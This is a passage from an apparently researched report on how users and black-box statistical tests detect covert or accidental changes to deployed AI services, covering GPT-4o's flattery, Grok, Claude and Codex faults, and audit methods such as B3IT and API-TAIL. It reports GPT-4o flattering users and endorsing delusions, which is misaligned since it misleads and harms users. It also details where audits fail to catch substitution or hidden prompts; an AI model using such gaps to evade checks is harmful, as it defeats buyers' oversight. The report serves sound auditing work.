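In April 2025 OpenAI updated the weights of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates. The company started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on Tuesday that free users had the old version back and paying users would get it later that day.

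OpenAI had not announced the update prominently because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, but users noticed it. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports of excessive praise, including support for delusions and destructive ideas. Willison (2025) wrote that several journalists had already contacted him about the problem.

Results from OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. In an A/B test, a trial on a small number of users, ratings and usage suggested that people liked the new model, so OpenAI overruled its testers' doubts and released the update.

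The ratings may also have contributed to the flattery. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. People often approve of answers that agree with them, so a company that also uses approval to test the model can mistake flattery for an improvement.

This incident is the most useful of the four for judging scope because the same update went first to a small A/B test group and then to everyone. OpenAI's account mentions no alarm from the small group. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. Even if each of them used it on only one day a week, about 71 million would be exposed on an average day, and the illustrative noticing rate of one in a million would produce about 71 useful reports a day. On the same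 basis, a test group of 100,000 (OpenAI did not publish the real size) would produce one report every ten weeks. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI was measuring whether the test group liked the model, not asking it to look for faults.

### Why users caught these changes quickly

Users needed no expertise to recognise the off-topic answers in May. Someone who asks about baseball and gets an answer about South Africa knows at once that it is wrong, without comparing it with an older answer or another user's. The antisemitic posts in July were just as easy to recognise.

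Grok's replies on X were also public, so more people saw the altered answers than had asked Grok anything. ChatGPT's conversations were private, so other people saw an altered answer only if the user chose to share it. But users could post screenshots, and others could then try similar questions and get similar flattery.

In February users had the text of the instruction, so they could make a specific accusation that xAI could confirm, rather than just point to a vague answer. Users can get this kind of evidence only when the change is in text that the model receives. A model can't output the rule that chose its server or the filter that edited its answer afterward.

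All four incidents had an obvious sign in the answers or in the prompt, so they don't show how readily people would notice a subtle global change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions the three Grok incidents alongside Anthropic's infrastructure bugs of 2025, which went undetected for weeks. Those bugs were harder to see and narrower in scope than the four incidents, so either difference could explain the delay.

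### Broad changes that were harder to notice

Two cases from 2026 come closer to separating scope from conspicuousness. The first concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints about worse answers to three changes in the software and instructions around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that the model did before answering. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.
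- On 26 March, an update meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour began clearing it at every turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive in those sessions until Anthropic fixed the fault on 10 April.
- On 16 April, Anthropic added length limits to the system prompt. It removed them on 20 April after one evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance.

Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Neither its staff's use of the product nor its evaluations initially reproduced the problems. The three changes affected different slices of traffic at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Human and automated code reviews also did not catch the second fault, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce internally. Anthropic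 took over a week to find and confirm the cause of that fault.

The company credited users who had sent feedback through the tool or posted specific, reproducible examples. Stella Laurenzo, a senior AI director at the chipmaker AMD, may have been one of them. According to the blog Rentier Digital, she filed a public report on 2 April with data from 6,852 sessions, 21 days before Anthropic published its explanation. Like the rare watchers described earlier, she had kept records and could date the decline. Willison (2026) wrote that two months of complaints had turned out to be "grounded in real problems".

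None of this was covert tampering, and Anthropic had told users in the product itself about the lower reasoning setting. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had also pointed to its public changelog before it published the fuller account. A similar secret change might have taken longer to trace, because users would have had no announcement to connect with what they noticed.

In the second case, described in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company's models began to mention goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI discovered this because users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked colleagues to include them in the resulting check. The increase did not seem alarming, and OpenAI found the cause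 only months later, after a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

The cause was a training reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward had favoured such metaphors. The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of the service. The habit also spread to responses that did not use the personality. One goblin in one answer looks harmless, so the company, which could count words across all its traffic, could establish the pattern much more easily than any single user could.

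The table compares how long the changes with known dates lasted.

| Change | What users could see | Time in place |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | Unrelated answers about South Africa | A few hours |
| Grok, July 2025 | Praise of Hitler in public posts | 16 hours |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Excessive flattery | About 5 days, including the rollback |
| Claude Code length limits, 2026 | Slightly worse code | 4 days |
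| Claude Code memory fault, 2026 | Forgetfulness and repetition | 15 days |
| Claude Code reasoning setting, 2026 | Less intelligent answers | 34 days |
| Goblins, 2025–26 | An occasional odd metaphor | About 4 months before OpenAI retired the personality |

The least conspicuous changes generally lasted longest, even when they reached a large share of users. But how long a change lasted also depended on how urgently the company acted. Anthropic kept the lower reasoning setting for weeks after users objected because it had chosen that setting deliberately, and OpenAI had little reason to fix the goblin issue quickly.

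The length limits are the exception, and probably the closest of these to a subtle global change. They applied across Claude Code on three models, and several weeks of internal testing had found no problem with them. They lasted only four days because Anthropic was already investigating complaints about the other faults and ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. Without those complaints, a 3% drop might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

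## Incidents limited to some requests, topics or accounts

Several changes to AI services in 2025 and 2026 affected only a share of requests, certain ways of using a product, certain topics or certain accounts. Some were software faults and others were company policies, and none was an insider's plot. They can still serve as natural experiments on the effect of scope, because the same kinds of conditions could limit a malicious change. They probably overstate how well crowd detection would work against an insider, since nobody was trying to conceal the faults and the companies wanted to find them.

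### A share of requests: Claude in 2025

The routing error at Anthropic is the most useful of these cases because its scope grew about twentyfold while the fault stayed the same. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's software began mistakenly sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming feature that would let the model read much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to the load balancer sent many more short requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

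While the error affected 0.8% of requests, Anthropic received complaints but had not identified a problem, and some of the complaints may have been unrelated to the error. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but engineers did not immediately connect them with the load balancer change because it had looked like ordinary maintenance. They deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the error began.

The wider scope also made complaints easier to confirm. Suppose ten people each repeated a complainant's prompt once, in a new conversation. The chance that all ten would reach the right servers and report that nothing was wrong was 92% when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, and 17% when 16% were.

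#### Requests and people

A small share of requests can involve a large share of users. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent about 44 requests would have a 30% chance of at least one error. Programmers can easily send that many, and the chance of misrouting was much higher at the end of August.

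However, routing was sticky, so some people had a run of poor answers while most saw nothing unusual. Anthropic describes the resulting reports as confusing and contradictory. An auditor who hears that a change affected 0.8% of requests should ask how many people were affected, and how heavily each of them was.

The error also affected customers who used Claude through other companies' cloud platforms, but much less often. On Amazon Bedrock, it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, counting from 12 August. On Google Cloud's Vertex AI, it affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests between 27 August and 16 September. Anthropic finished installing the fix on its own service and on Vertex AI by 16 September, and on Bedrock by 18 September.

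#### Two other faults in the same week

Two other faults began just before the complaints jumped, so the growth in the routing error's scope may not be why Anthropic found it.

On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers that use Google's chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to words that should almost never have appeared. Someone who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. The problem affected the models Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

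The third fault came from an attempted repair. Since December 2024, Anthropic had used a workaround for a bug that sometimes discarded the most probable next word. On 26 August, its engineers replaced the code that chooses words and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. The change exposed a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into chip instructions. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Haiku 3.5 and believes it may have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

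At least two faults, and perhaps all three, were therefore affecting Sonnet 4 when the complaints jumped. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of the new complaints each fault caused. The best period for judging the effect of scope is 5 to 24 August, because the routing error was then the only known fault. In that period it affected 0.8% of requests and went unidentified.

The other two faults are better evidence of how easily faults are noticed. After eight days, Anthropic removed the one that produced stray characters. It removed the compiler fault from Haiku 3.5 after nine days but from Opus 3 only after 17, when it noticed user reports that fitted the same pattern. Engineers never reproduced the compiler fault on Sonnet 4 but removed the code there as a precaution. This fault was hard to diagnose because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the result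 could depend on whether debugging tools were running. Anthropic did not publish the share of requests that either fault affected, so their scope can't be compared with that of the routing error.

#### Why Anthropic took so long

Anthropic gives several reasons why the decline was hard to diagnose. Its evaluations did not pick up what users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The symptoms differed between platforms, so the reports did not point to one cause. The company also knew complaints were rising online but had no clear way to match them with its recent changes.

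Privacy rules added to the difficulty. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations with Claude, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback, so an engineer may be unable to open the conversation that would reveal a fault. A user who submits an odd answer as feedback gives the engineers something they can examine. The same rules would presumably slow an investigation into a malicious change, although they also protect users from prying insiders.

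Anthropic's public updates show how gradually it worked out what had happened. On 9 September, five weeks after the routing error began, the company announced in *Model output quality* (2025), a log on its status page, that it had fixed the routing error and the compiler bug. It thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the faults, and said it was still looking into reports about Opus 4.1. On 12 September it added that the compiler bug had also affected Opus 3. Anthropic first mentioned the stray characters in its full account of 17 September, although engineers had removed their cause two weeks earlier.

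### A fault in fewer than one Codex session in 400

Users helped OpenAI find an even rarer fault a few weeks later, because its symptom was so strange. OpenAI had released GPT-5-Codex, a model for its programming agent Codex, on 15 September 2025. Complaints that Codex was performing worse then grew for several weeks. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), written with the Codex team, reports that neither the team's own use of the product nor its main product statistics showed an obvious problem. The team still assigned some of its best engineers to investigate.

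The engineers found no single large cause, but they traced some users' reports of the model switching languages in mid-sentence to a bug in the code that restricts which words the model may choose next. In one example, an English explanation of a program ended in Korean. Users can easily recognize such a switch as a fault rather than ordinary variation in the model's answers. The engineers estimated that the bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, less than a third of the initial share for Claude's routing error (though one figure counts sessions and the other requests). The account doesn't include the date the bug began, so it is unclear how long users took to expose it.

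Better reporting tools also helped. The team changed Codex's feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation through the system to the hardware that ran it. With that much detail, an engineer can learn something from a single report without waiting for others that match. The team was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

OpenAI's engineers also found that some of the company's older hardware performed slightly worse, so the quality of an answer depended a little on where the request ran. They discovered this by testing each type of hardware and by modelling how the rate at which users came back varied with hardware, software version, subscription and other details. Users could hardly have found it themselves, because they had no way of knowing which machine had answered them. The company removed the older hardware.

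The investigation also gives an idea of how many conditions a normal product contains. To simplify the system, the team removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches engineers use to turn a change on or off, often for only some users. It was still removing another 80. Ten independent on-off switches allow 1,024 combinations, so two customers of the same product may be using noticeably different software. The team also moved every OpenAI employee to the setup that outside customers had, because staff with a different setup might never encounter a customer's problem.

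Users had suspected a steady decline in Codex, but the team found several smaller problems instead. Many users can therefore notice that something is wrong without correctly identifying the problem.

### Ways of using a product: Claude Code in 2026

The three changes that Anthropic made to Claude Code in March and April 2026 reached many users, but each applied under different conditions. The lower reasoning setting applied to people who used Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 and kept the default. The memory fault affected the same two models, but only in sessions left idle for over an hour. The length limits applied to those two models and the new Opus 4.7.

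InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that users described very different symptoms depending on when they used the tool and which features they relied on. In late March, for example, someone with short sessions would have encountered the lower reasoning setting but not the memory fault, while someone who left a session idle during a long break would have encountered both.

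Whether users were affected also depended on how they reached Claude. In its report of 23 April, Anthropic said the changes had affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to the model. The company could confirm immediately that the API was working normally. A developer who tested the model through the API would also have found nothing wrong, even though the complaints were justified. Fortune reported that some Claude Code users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints.

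The memory fault shows how an ordinary condition can prevent people from reproducing a problem, even when they try in good faith. The fault appeared only when a user left a session for more than an hour and then continued it, so anyone who copied a complainant's prompt into a new session would have got a normal answer. Few users would think to mention such a break in a bug report. An internal experiment with message queues also complicated testing by Anthropic's staff, and an unrelated change to the display of Claude's reasoning suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions. Staff missed the fault even when they tested the versions that customers used.

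Anthropic believes the fault also made some users reach their usage limits faster than expected. Claude Code normally saves money by reusing text it has already processed, and the fault prevented some of this reuse by repeatedly deleting old reasoning. A subscriber can see when her allowance runs out early, whereas whether Claude has become forgetful is partly a matter of judgement. The complaints about usage limits arrived separately from those about forgetfulness, so somebody still had to work out that they had the same cause.

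People can also notice a change and do nothing about it. After users objected to the lower reasoning setting, Anthropic added notices at startup and an easier way to choose another level, but most users kept the default. Some may have preferred the faster answers and others may not have read the notices, so Anthropic could infer little from their silence about whether they had noticed a difference.

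### Topics: ChatGPT's safety routing and Grok 4's searches

In September 2025, OpenAI began switching some ChatGPT conversations to a different model when they turned to sensitive or emotional subjects. The company had said on 2 September that it would soon do this for conversations with signs of acute distress. Late in the month, people who had chosen the older model GPT-4o complained that some replies no longer sounded like it. They found that ChatGPT's interface, and the data it sent to their browsers, showed another model's name. On 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI was testing a safety system that switched models one message at a time. OpenAI did not give the exact start date or the share of messages affected, but users seem to have discovered the switching within days.

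These users were unusually well placed to notice. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 that August, then restored it for paying customers after protests. Many who went back to it were attached to its manner and talked to it every day, so they had a detailed idea of how it ought to answer. They were already in touch with one another and suspicious of the company.

A narrow change can still be reported often if it affects a group like this. Suppose a change reaches 10,000 people and, as before, a watcher has a 1% chance of catching and reporting it on any day. If one user in 10,000 is a watcher, the group would produce one report every 100 days on average. If one in ten is a watcher, it would produce ten reports a day. The one-in-ten share is invented, but the example shows that the kind of users exposed can matter as much as their number. The condition that triggered the change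 also made it easier to detect, because any user with access to GPT-4o could bring up an emotional subject and see whether the model changed.

Whether Grok 4 searched for Musk's views also depended on the topic. xAI released the model on 9 July 2025, and users noticed the searches within about two days because Grok displayed them, along with a version of its reasoning, as it worked. Willison asked it for a one-word answer about whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and watched it search X for Musk's posts about the conflict.

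Users could not have told from Grok's one-word answer alone where it got its opinion. Without the displayed searches, they would have had to ask many contentious questions and compare the answers with Musk's positions, and any agreement might have been a coincidence. According to xAI's later explanation, nobody had written a rule to make Grok look up Musk's positions, so the case is better evidence of what users can learn from a visible record than of how people might detect a deliberate rule.

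### Accounts: Codex users moved to an older model

Of these cases, the one in February 2026 came closest to a change aimed at selected people. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) announced a new programming model on 5 February, the first that OpenAI treated as having a "High" capability for cyberattacks under its own safety rules. The company therefore used classifiers to look for suspicious activity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for developers, explains that the system sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, an older model less capable in this area.

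Many of the checks applied to whole accounts, though OpenAI said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. An affected customer could regain the newer model by verifying her identity through a programme for security work. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, which describes the programme, publicly warned that the measures might affect developers and security professionals while the company adjusted its classifiers. But a customer did not necessarily learn that the system had moved her off the newer model. When the developer page described the notices of these switches, only the latest test version of Codex's command-line program displayed them, and OpenAI expected to add them to its other programs within days.

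#### How one customer found out

A paying customer described the discovery in *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News. He had been using Codex since the morning of 12 February when, in the afternoon, it suddenly became much slower and felt very different, so he turned on its detailed logs. A response at 20:41 UTC was logged as coming from GPT-5.2, although he had selected GPT-5.3-Codex. He posted the log line and asked whether anyone else had seen the same thing. According to a later comment, the rerouting came back even after its writer had verified his identity, but he could now recognise it quickly.

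Without the logs, a customer whose account had been rerouted would have had trouble showing that his complaint about the model's speed or feel differed from other users' complaints. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, also titled *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, one user had already found the genuine new model about three times slower than its predecessor and wondered whether many people were using it at once. Another suspected that OpenAI was quietly testing different models on its customers.

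Outsiders usually can't reproduce changes limited to certain accounts. The name in the log also solved this problem, because other affected customers could look for it in their own logs. They could do this without his prompt, code or login, and without having to agree on whether the answers had become worse.

Concentrating the change on certain accounts probably made it easier to notice as well. Suppose a change affects 1% of a service's traffic. If it affects 1% of each user's requests, users get an occasional poor answer that is easy to dismiss, whereas if it affects every request from 1% of accounts, those users see their answers change abruptly within a day. Concentration doesn't make the change easier to notice if the change is subtle, or if it has applied since the account was opened and the user has nothing to compare it with.

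#### How many people OpenAI wrongly flagged

OpenAI expected the measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic", according to its developer page. It acknowledges there that the system may occasionally flag legitimate work, but doesn't say how many people these mistakes affect. The share of traffic doesn't measure this, and it could be tiny even if a few accounts were heavily affected because they lost the newer model for everything they did.

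Mistakes continued for at least two months. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, collects complaints from Codex's public issue tracker. In one from April, a user said the system had flagged him for routine work on an interface. Another user had been optimising a machine-learning model for a competition. The article is one developer's blog post and relies on users' accounts of their own work, so it shows that people kept reporting errors but not how common the errors were. Vaughan also points out that organisations with compliance duties may have work done by a different model from the one they configured, and would need to check their records to know.

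### How far narrow scope delayed discovery

Delay is not measured the same way in every case. Some figures run until users exposed the change, and others run until the company fixed it, because nobody published an earlier date.

| Case | Share affected | Time to discovery | Sign that gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude routing error, 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, later up to 16% | About 3 to 4 weeks until Anthropic investigated | More complaints, which persisted |
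| Claude stray characters, 2025 | Not published | At most 8 days | Thai or Chinese text in English answers |
| Codex language switching, 2025 | Fewer than 0.25% of sessions | Unknown | Answers that changed language in mid-sentence |
| Claude Code memory fault, 2026 | Sessions left idle for over an hour | At most 15 days | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| ChatGPT safety routing, 2025 | Not published | Probably days | A change of tone, then the name of another model |
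| Grok 4's searches, 2025 | Some contentious questions | About 2 days after release | Searches displayed on screen |
| GPT-5.3-Codex rerouting, 2026 | "A very small portion of traffic" | Same day, for one customer | Slower answers, then the model's name in a log |

Narrow scope seems to have delayed discovery of Claude's routing error, which Anthropic did not identify while it affected only 0.8% of requests. Narrow scope also made the Claude Code memory fault harder to reproduce. But the rerouting of Codex accounts was probably narrow too, and one customer identified it in an afternoon. He had a record that named the model, while Claude users who got bad answers had no such record. ChatGPT's users had both a record and a community that was looking for problems.

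This should reassure a buyer only if the record covers the kind of change that worries her. A model label shows when a different model answered, but not when someone altered the filters or decoding settings around the right model. In Anthropic's routing error, the requests did reach Sonnet 4, but on the wrong servers. The serving layer also writes the label, so the label is good evidence if a company reports its own routing honestly, but weaker evidence if an insider has access to that software.

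The routing error, as it occurred on Vertex AI, comes closest to a change with none of these advantages. It affected fewer than four requests in a million there, so customers would have had to send at least 250,000 requests, on average, to encounter it once, and even then the answer would only have been worse than usual. Anthropic's account mentions no reports from these customers. The company knew what to look for because the same error had become thousands of times more common on its own service. If the error had occurred only on Vertex AI, it might well never have been found.

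## Statistical tests that look for changes from a single account

Outsiders can send a service the same prompts many times and test statistically whether its answers have changed. Since 2024, researchers have published several such black-box tests, which use only the service's responses. Some can detect changes far too small for any user to notice, at a cost of less than a dollar a year. But a tester sends these prompts from her own account, so she can find a targeted change only if it applies to her.

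### Why one odd answer proves nothing

Language models asked to pick a number at random from a list tend to favour certain numbers, and the favourites differ from model to model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) bases its test on questions like this.

Suppose an unaltered service, asked for a number from one to ten, answers 7 in 70% of cases. If the service answers 3 today, the tester learns almost nothing, because it already gave other numbers 30% of the time. She has to ask enough times to compare today's distribution of answers with the earlier one.

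Suppose that a change to the service lowers the share of 7s to 50%. The tester asks 50 times and decides in advance to flag the service if 29 or fewer of the answers are 7. She would flag an unchanged service 4.8% of the time, which is the test's false-alarm rate, and the changed service 90% of the time, which is its power. Lowering the threshold to 26 would reduce the false-alarm rate to 0.6%, but it would also reduce the power to 66%. She can improve both only by asking more times or finding a more revealing question.

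The false-alarm rate matters more when a test runs continuously. A tester who ran the 4.8% version every hour would get about 420 false alarms a year.

Power also depends on how many of her requests the change affects. If it applied to a random tenth of them, the share of 7s would fall only from 70% to 68%, and the test would flag the service about 9% of the time. If it applied to none of them, the test would flag the service 4.8% of the time, the same rate as for an unchanged service.

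### From whole answers to a single word

In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin proposed model equality testing, an early test for language models. It treats two services as equal only if, for every prompt, they give each possible answer with the same probability. The tester collects answers from both services and counts the positions at which pairs of answers differ. If answers from different services differ more than answers from the same service do, the test flags a difference. The test can also compare one service on two dates.

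Comparing raw text can mislead because a formatting difference can trigger the test. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a Mistral model at one provider, and it flagged a difference in every trial. The provider's software had dropped the space at the start of each answer. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged a difference in 21% of trials.

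Their own test works for models whose weights are public. The tester sends each prompt once to the service and 100 times to her own copy of the model. She scores each answer by how far down her copy's list of likely next words its words appear, then ranks the service's score among the 100 from her copy. If the service runs the same model, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks from many prompts should be spread evenly. They tend to bunch together if the service runs a different model.

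Zhu and colleagues tried this with a substitute model answering anywhere from none to all of the requests, and averaged the test's power over that range. The average was between 0.86 and 0.90 when the substitute had a hidden system prompt meant to remove its safeguards. It was between 0.39 and 0.64 when the substitute was the same model with its weights stored in 4 bits each, which saves money but slightly degrades the answers. For 8-bit versions of two models it was about 0.05, the false-alarm rate they had chosen, so the test was no better than chance at detecting them.

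Some services return both text and the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each likely next token (a word or piece of a word). These log probabilities contain far more information than the one token that is drawn. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", ask for one token back and record its log probabilities and those of the likely alternatives. The values vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compare the average values from two periods and check how often randomly reshuffling the data would produce as large a gap.

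This method can detect a change as small as one step of further training (fine-tuning) on a single example. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly tests for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $146 for model equality testing. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints (each one provider's version of one model) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked four providers about some earlier suspected changes, two didn't answer and two said they could not share details.

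The method works only if the provider returns these numbers. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned them.

### B3IT and prompts that are nearly tied

B3IT, a later method from some of the same researchers, needs only the model's output text. It relies on what Chauvin and colleagues call "border inputs", which are prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two tokens.

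Near-ties are sensitive to small changes in the model when the temperature is low. Before the software draws a token, the model gives every candidate a score. If the gap between the top two scores is g and the temperature is T, the leading token is e^(g/T) times as likely as the runner-up. Suppose the two are tied, and somebody then alters the model so that the gap becomes 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the split moves from 50–50 to about 51–49, and a tester would need roughly 14,000 answers to detect this with 90% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. At a temperature of 0.01, the same change moves the split to more than 99–1, so ten answers would usually be enough.

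A low temperature helps detect a change only if the top tokens are nearly tied. If the leading token's logit were 2 higher than the runner-up's at a temperature of 0.01, the leading token would be e^200 times as likely, and the service would give the same answer before and after the change.

Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this. For two candidate tokens, one with probability p, their measure of how much a single answer reveals reduces to p(1 − p)δ²/T², where δ is the shift in the gap. When the tokens are tied, p(1 − p) is one quarter, so the measure grows without limit as T approaches zero. Otherwise, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than T², and the measure falls to zero.

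Exact ties are common in practice, although the scores can take so many values that ties should be almost impossible. They occur because computers round the scores and because a model's calculations vary slightly with the other requests it is processing at the time.

The procedure has three stages:

1. The tester sends many one-token prompts, each three times, at the lowest temperature the service allows. She keeps those that produce more than one answer. A prompt with an even split has a 75% chance of revealing itself in three tries.
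2. She sends each of up to five of these prompts 50 times to record the usual balance.
3. At every later check she sends each prompt three times and measures how far the balance has moved, averaged over the prompts.

She needs several prompts because, even if nothing has changed, a prompt with two equally likely answers gives the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time. All five prompts would do so by chance only about once in a thousand checks.

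#### Cost and coverage

Chauvin and colleagues measure accuracy as the chance that a test scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. On small open models that they had altered by known amounts, B3IT reached 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year, assuming hourly checks at GPT-4.1's price. Model equality testing reached 0.88 at best, at a cost of $67 a year. On the cheaper commercial endpoints they monitored, hourly B3IT checks would cost $0.52 a year on average.

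They also searched for border inputs on 131 endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers. Using up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 78% of the endpoints. But they left out every endpoint with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, which excludes the expensive flagship models that many companies buy. The method also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the tester could not see the model's first token.

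In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI confirmed one of them by announcing in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another. Two more may have had a similar explanation. Nobody has established the cause of the others, and the test itself can't distinguish an insider's edit from a routine update. Routine updates are frequent enough for this to matter, since the log-probability study found almost one suspected change per endpoint per year.

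Both methods examine only the start of an answer. The log-probability researchers acknowledge that this misses changes that affect only later text, such as a setting that shortens answers, but they consider these rare because most changes alter the model's parameters. That is reasonable for ordinary updates but less reassuring for changes to the serving layer, where an output filter can edit the last sentence of an answer without affecting its first word.

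### API-TAIL and answers that don't fit the model

B3IT can show that a service has changed since an earlier date. A buyer may also want to know whether the service has been running the model it claims all along. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test designed to detect providers that secretly send a share of requests to a cheaper model. The tester needs the claimed model's weights because she uses her own copy to judge the answers.

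Honest providers complicate this because they run the same model in different ways. They may choose another temperature, penalise repeated words or add a default system prompt, usually without documenting it. Such choices tend to shift all of a provider's answers a little, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that fit the claimed model badly. API-TAIL distinguishes these two patterns in three steps.

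1. **Score each answer.** The tester runs the answer through her copy of the model and records how surprising each token was, measured as minus the logarithm of its probability. She adds up these values, subtracts the total that the model would produce on average, and divides by the standard deviation. If an answer's total is 58, when the expected total is 40 and the standard deviation is 5, its score is 3.6.
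2. **Fit one temperature to the whole batch.** She tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and picks the one at which the scores add up to a number closest to zero. If the provider uses a higher temperature than usual, all its answers look slightly too surprising, and this step corrects for it. An answer from another model usually remains surprising at any temperature.
3. **Count the outliers.** She counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the service if there are too many. To decide how many is too many, she generates answers with her own copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration she finds the count that no more than 5% of honest batches exceed, and she uses the highest of these as her threshold.

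If the scores followed a normal distribution, an average of only about 0.3 out of 200 honest answers would be outliers, meaning they score above 3. But the thresholds were set at between 5 and 8 outliers, because honest configurations differ in ways that a single temperature can't fully account for. These higher thresholds make it hard to detect a provider that substitutes another model for a small share of requests. If the provider does this for 10% of 200 requests, about 20 answers come from the other model, and eight outliers are enough to exceed a threshold of 7. At 5%, only about ten answers come from the other model, so most of them would have to be outliers.

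#### How much it caught

Mei and colleagues tested the method on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, with short answers of up to 30 tokens and longer ones of up to 400. They simulated dishonest providers by mixing answers from the claimed model with real answers from substitutes, across 16 combinations of model, substitute and answer length.

With 200 requests, the test had a power of at least 0.69 to detect 10% substitution in 13 of the 16 combinations. It reached that power in seven combinations at 5% substitution and in 15 at 25%. The table gives some of the individual results.

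| Claimed model and substitute | Answers | 5% substituted | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Short | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, replaced by a smaller Gemma model | Short | 0.29 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by its previous release from an outside provider | Short | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| The same | Long | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
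| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by its previous release from the developer's own platform | Long | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The test almost never caught the substitute in the last row. Even with 400 requests, twice as many, its power was 0.00 for 10% substitution and 0.07 for 25%. Yet it worked well in the previous row, where a different company served the same older model. Detection can depend on how a company serves the substitute as well as on which model it is, so a buyer can't assume that a test with good average results will catch the substitution she is worried about.

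The false-alarm rate was at most 0.069 on each of the 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest and ordinary. They had excluded providers that ignored the requested temperature, heavily compressed the weights or documented adding their own system prompt. The test flagged one provider of the last kind in 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of long-answer ones. This suggests that the test could help find hidden instructions that apply to every request, but it also shows that a flag does not prove dishonesty.

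The false-alarm rate also depends on the list of legitimate configurations. When Mei and colleagues removed word-repetition penalties from the list, the rate for the Qwen developer's own service rose to 27% on short answers.

They also found that adapted versions of model equality testing and the rank-based test had no power against 10% substitution with 200 requests. They set all the tests to tolerate the same range of honest configurations, whereas Zhu and colleagues kept the decoding settings fixed in the original rank-based experiments. The older tests may still be useful to someone who knows exactly how the provider runs the model.

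An API-TAIL audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

### Testing a model whose weights are secret

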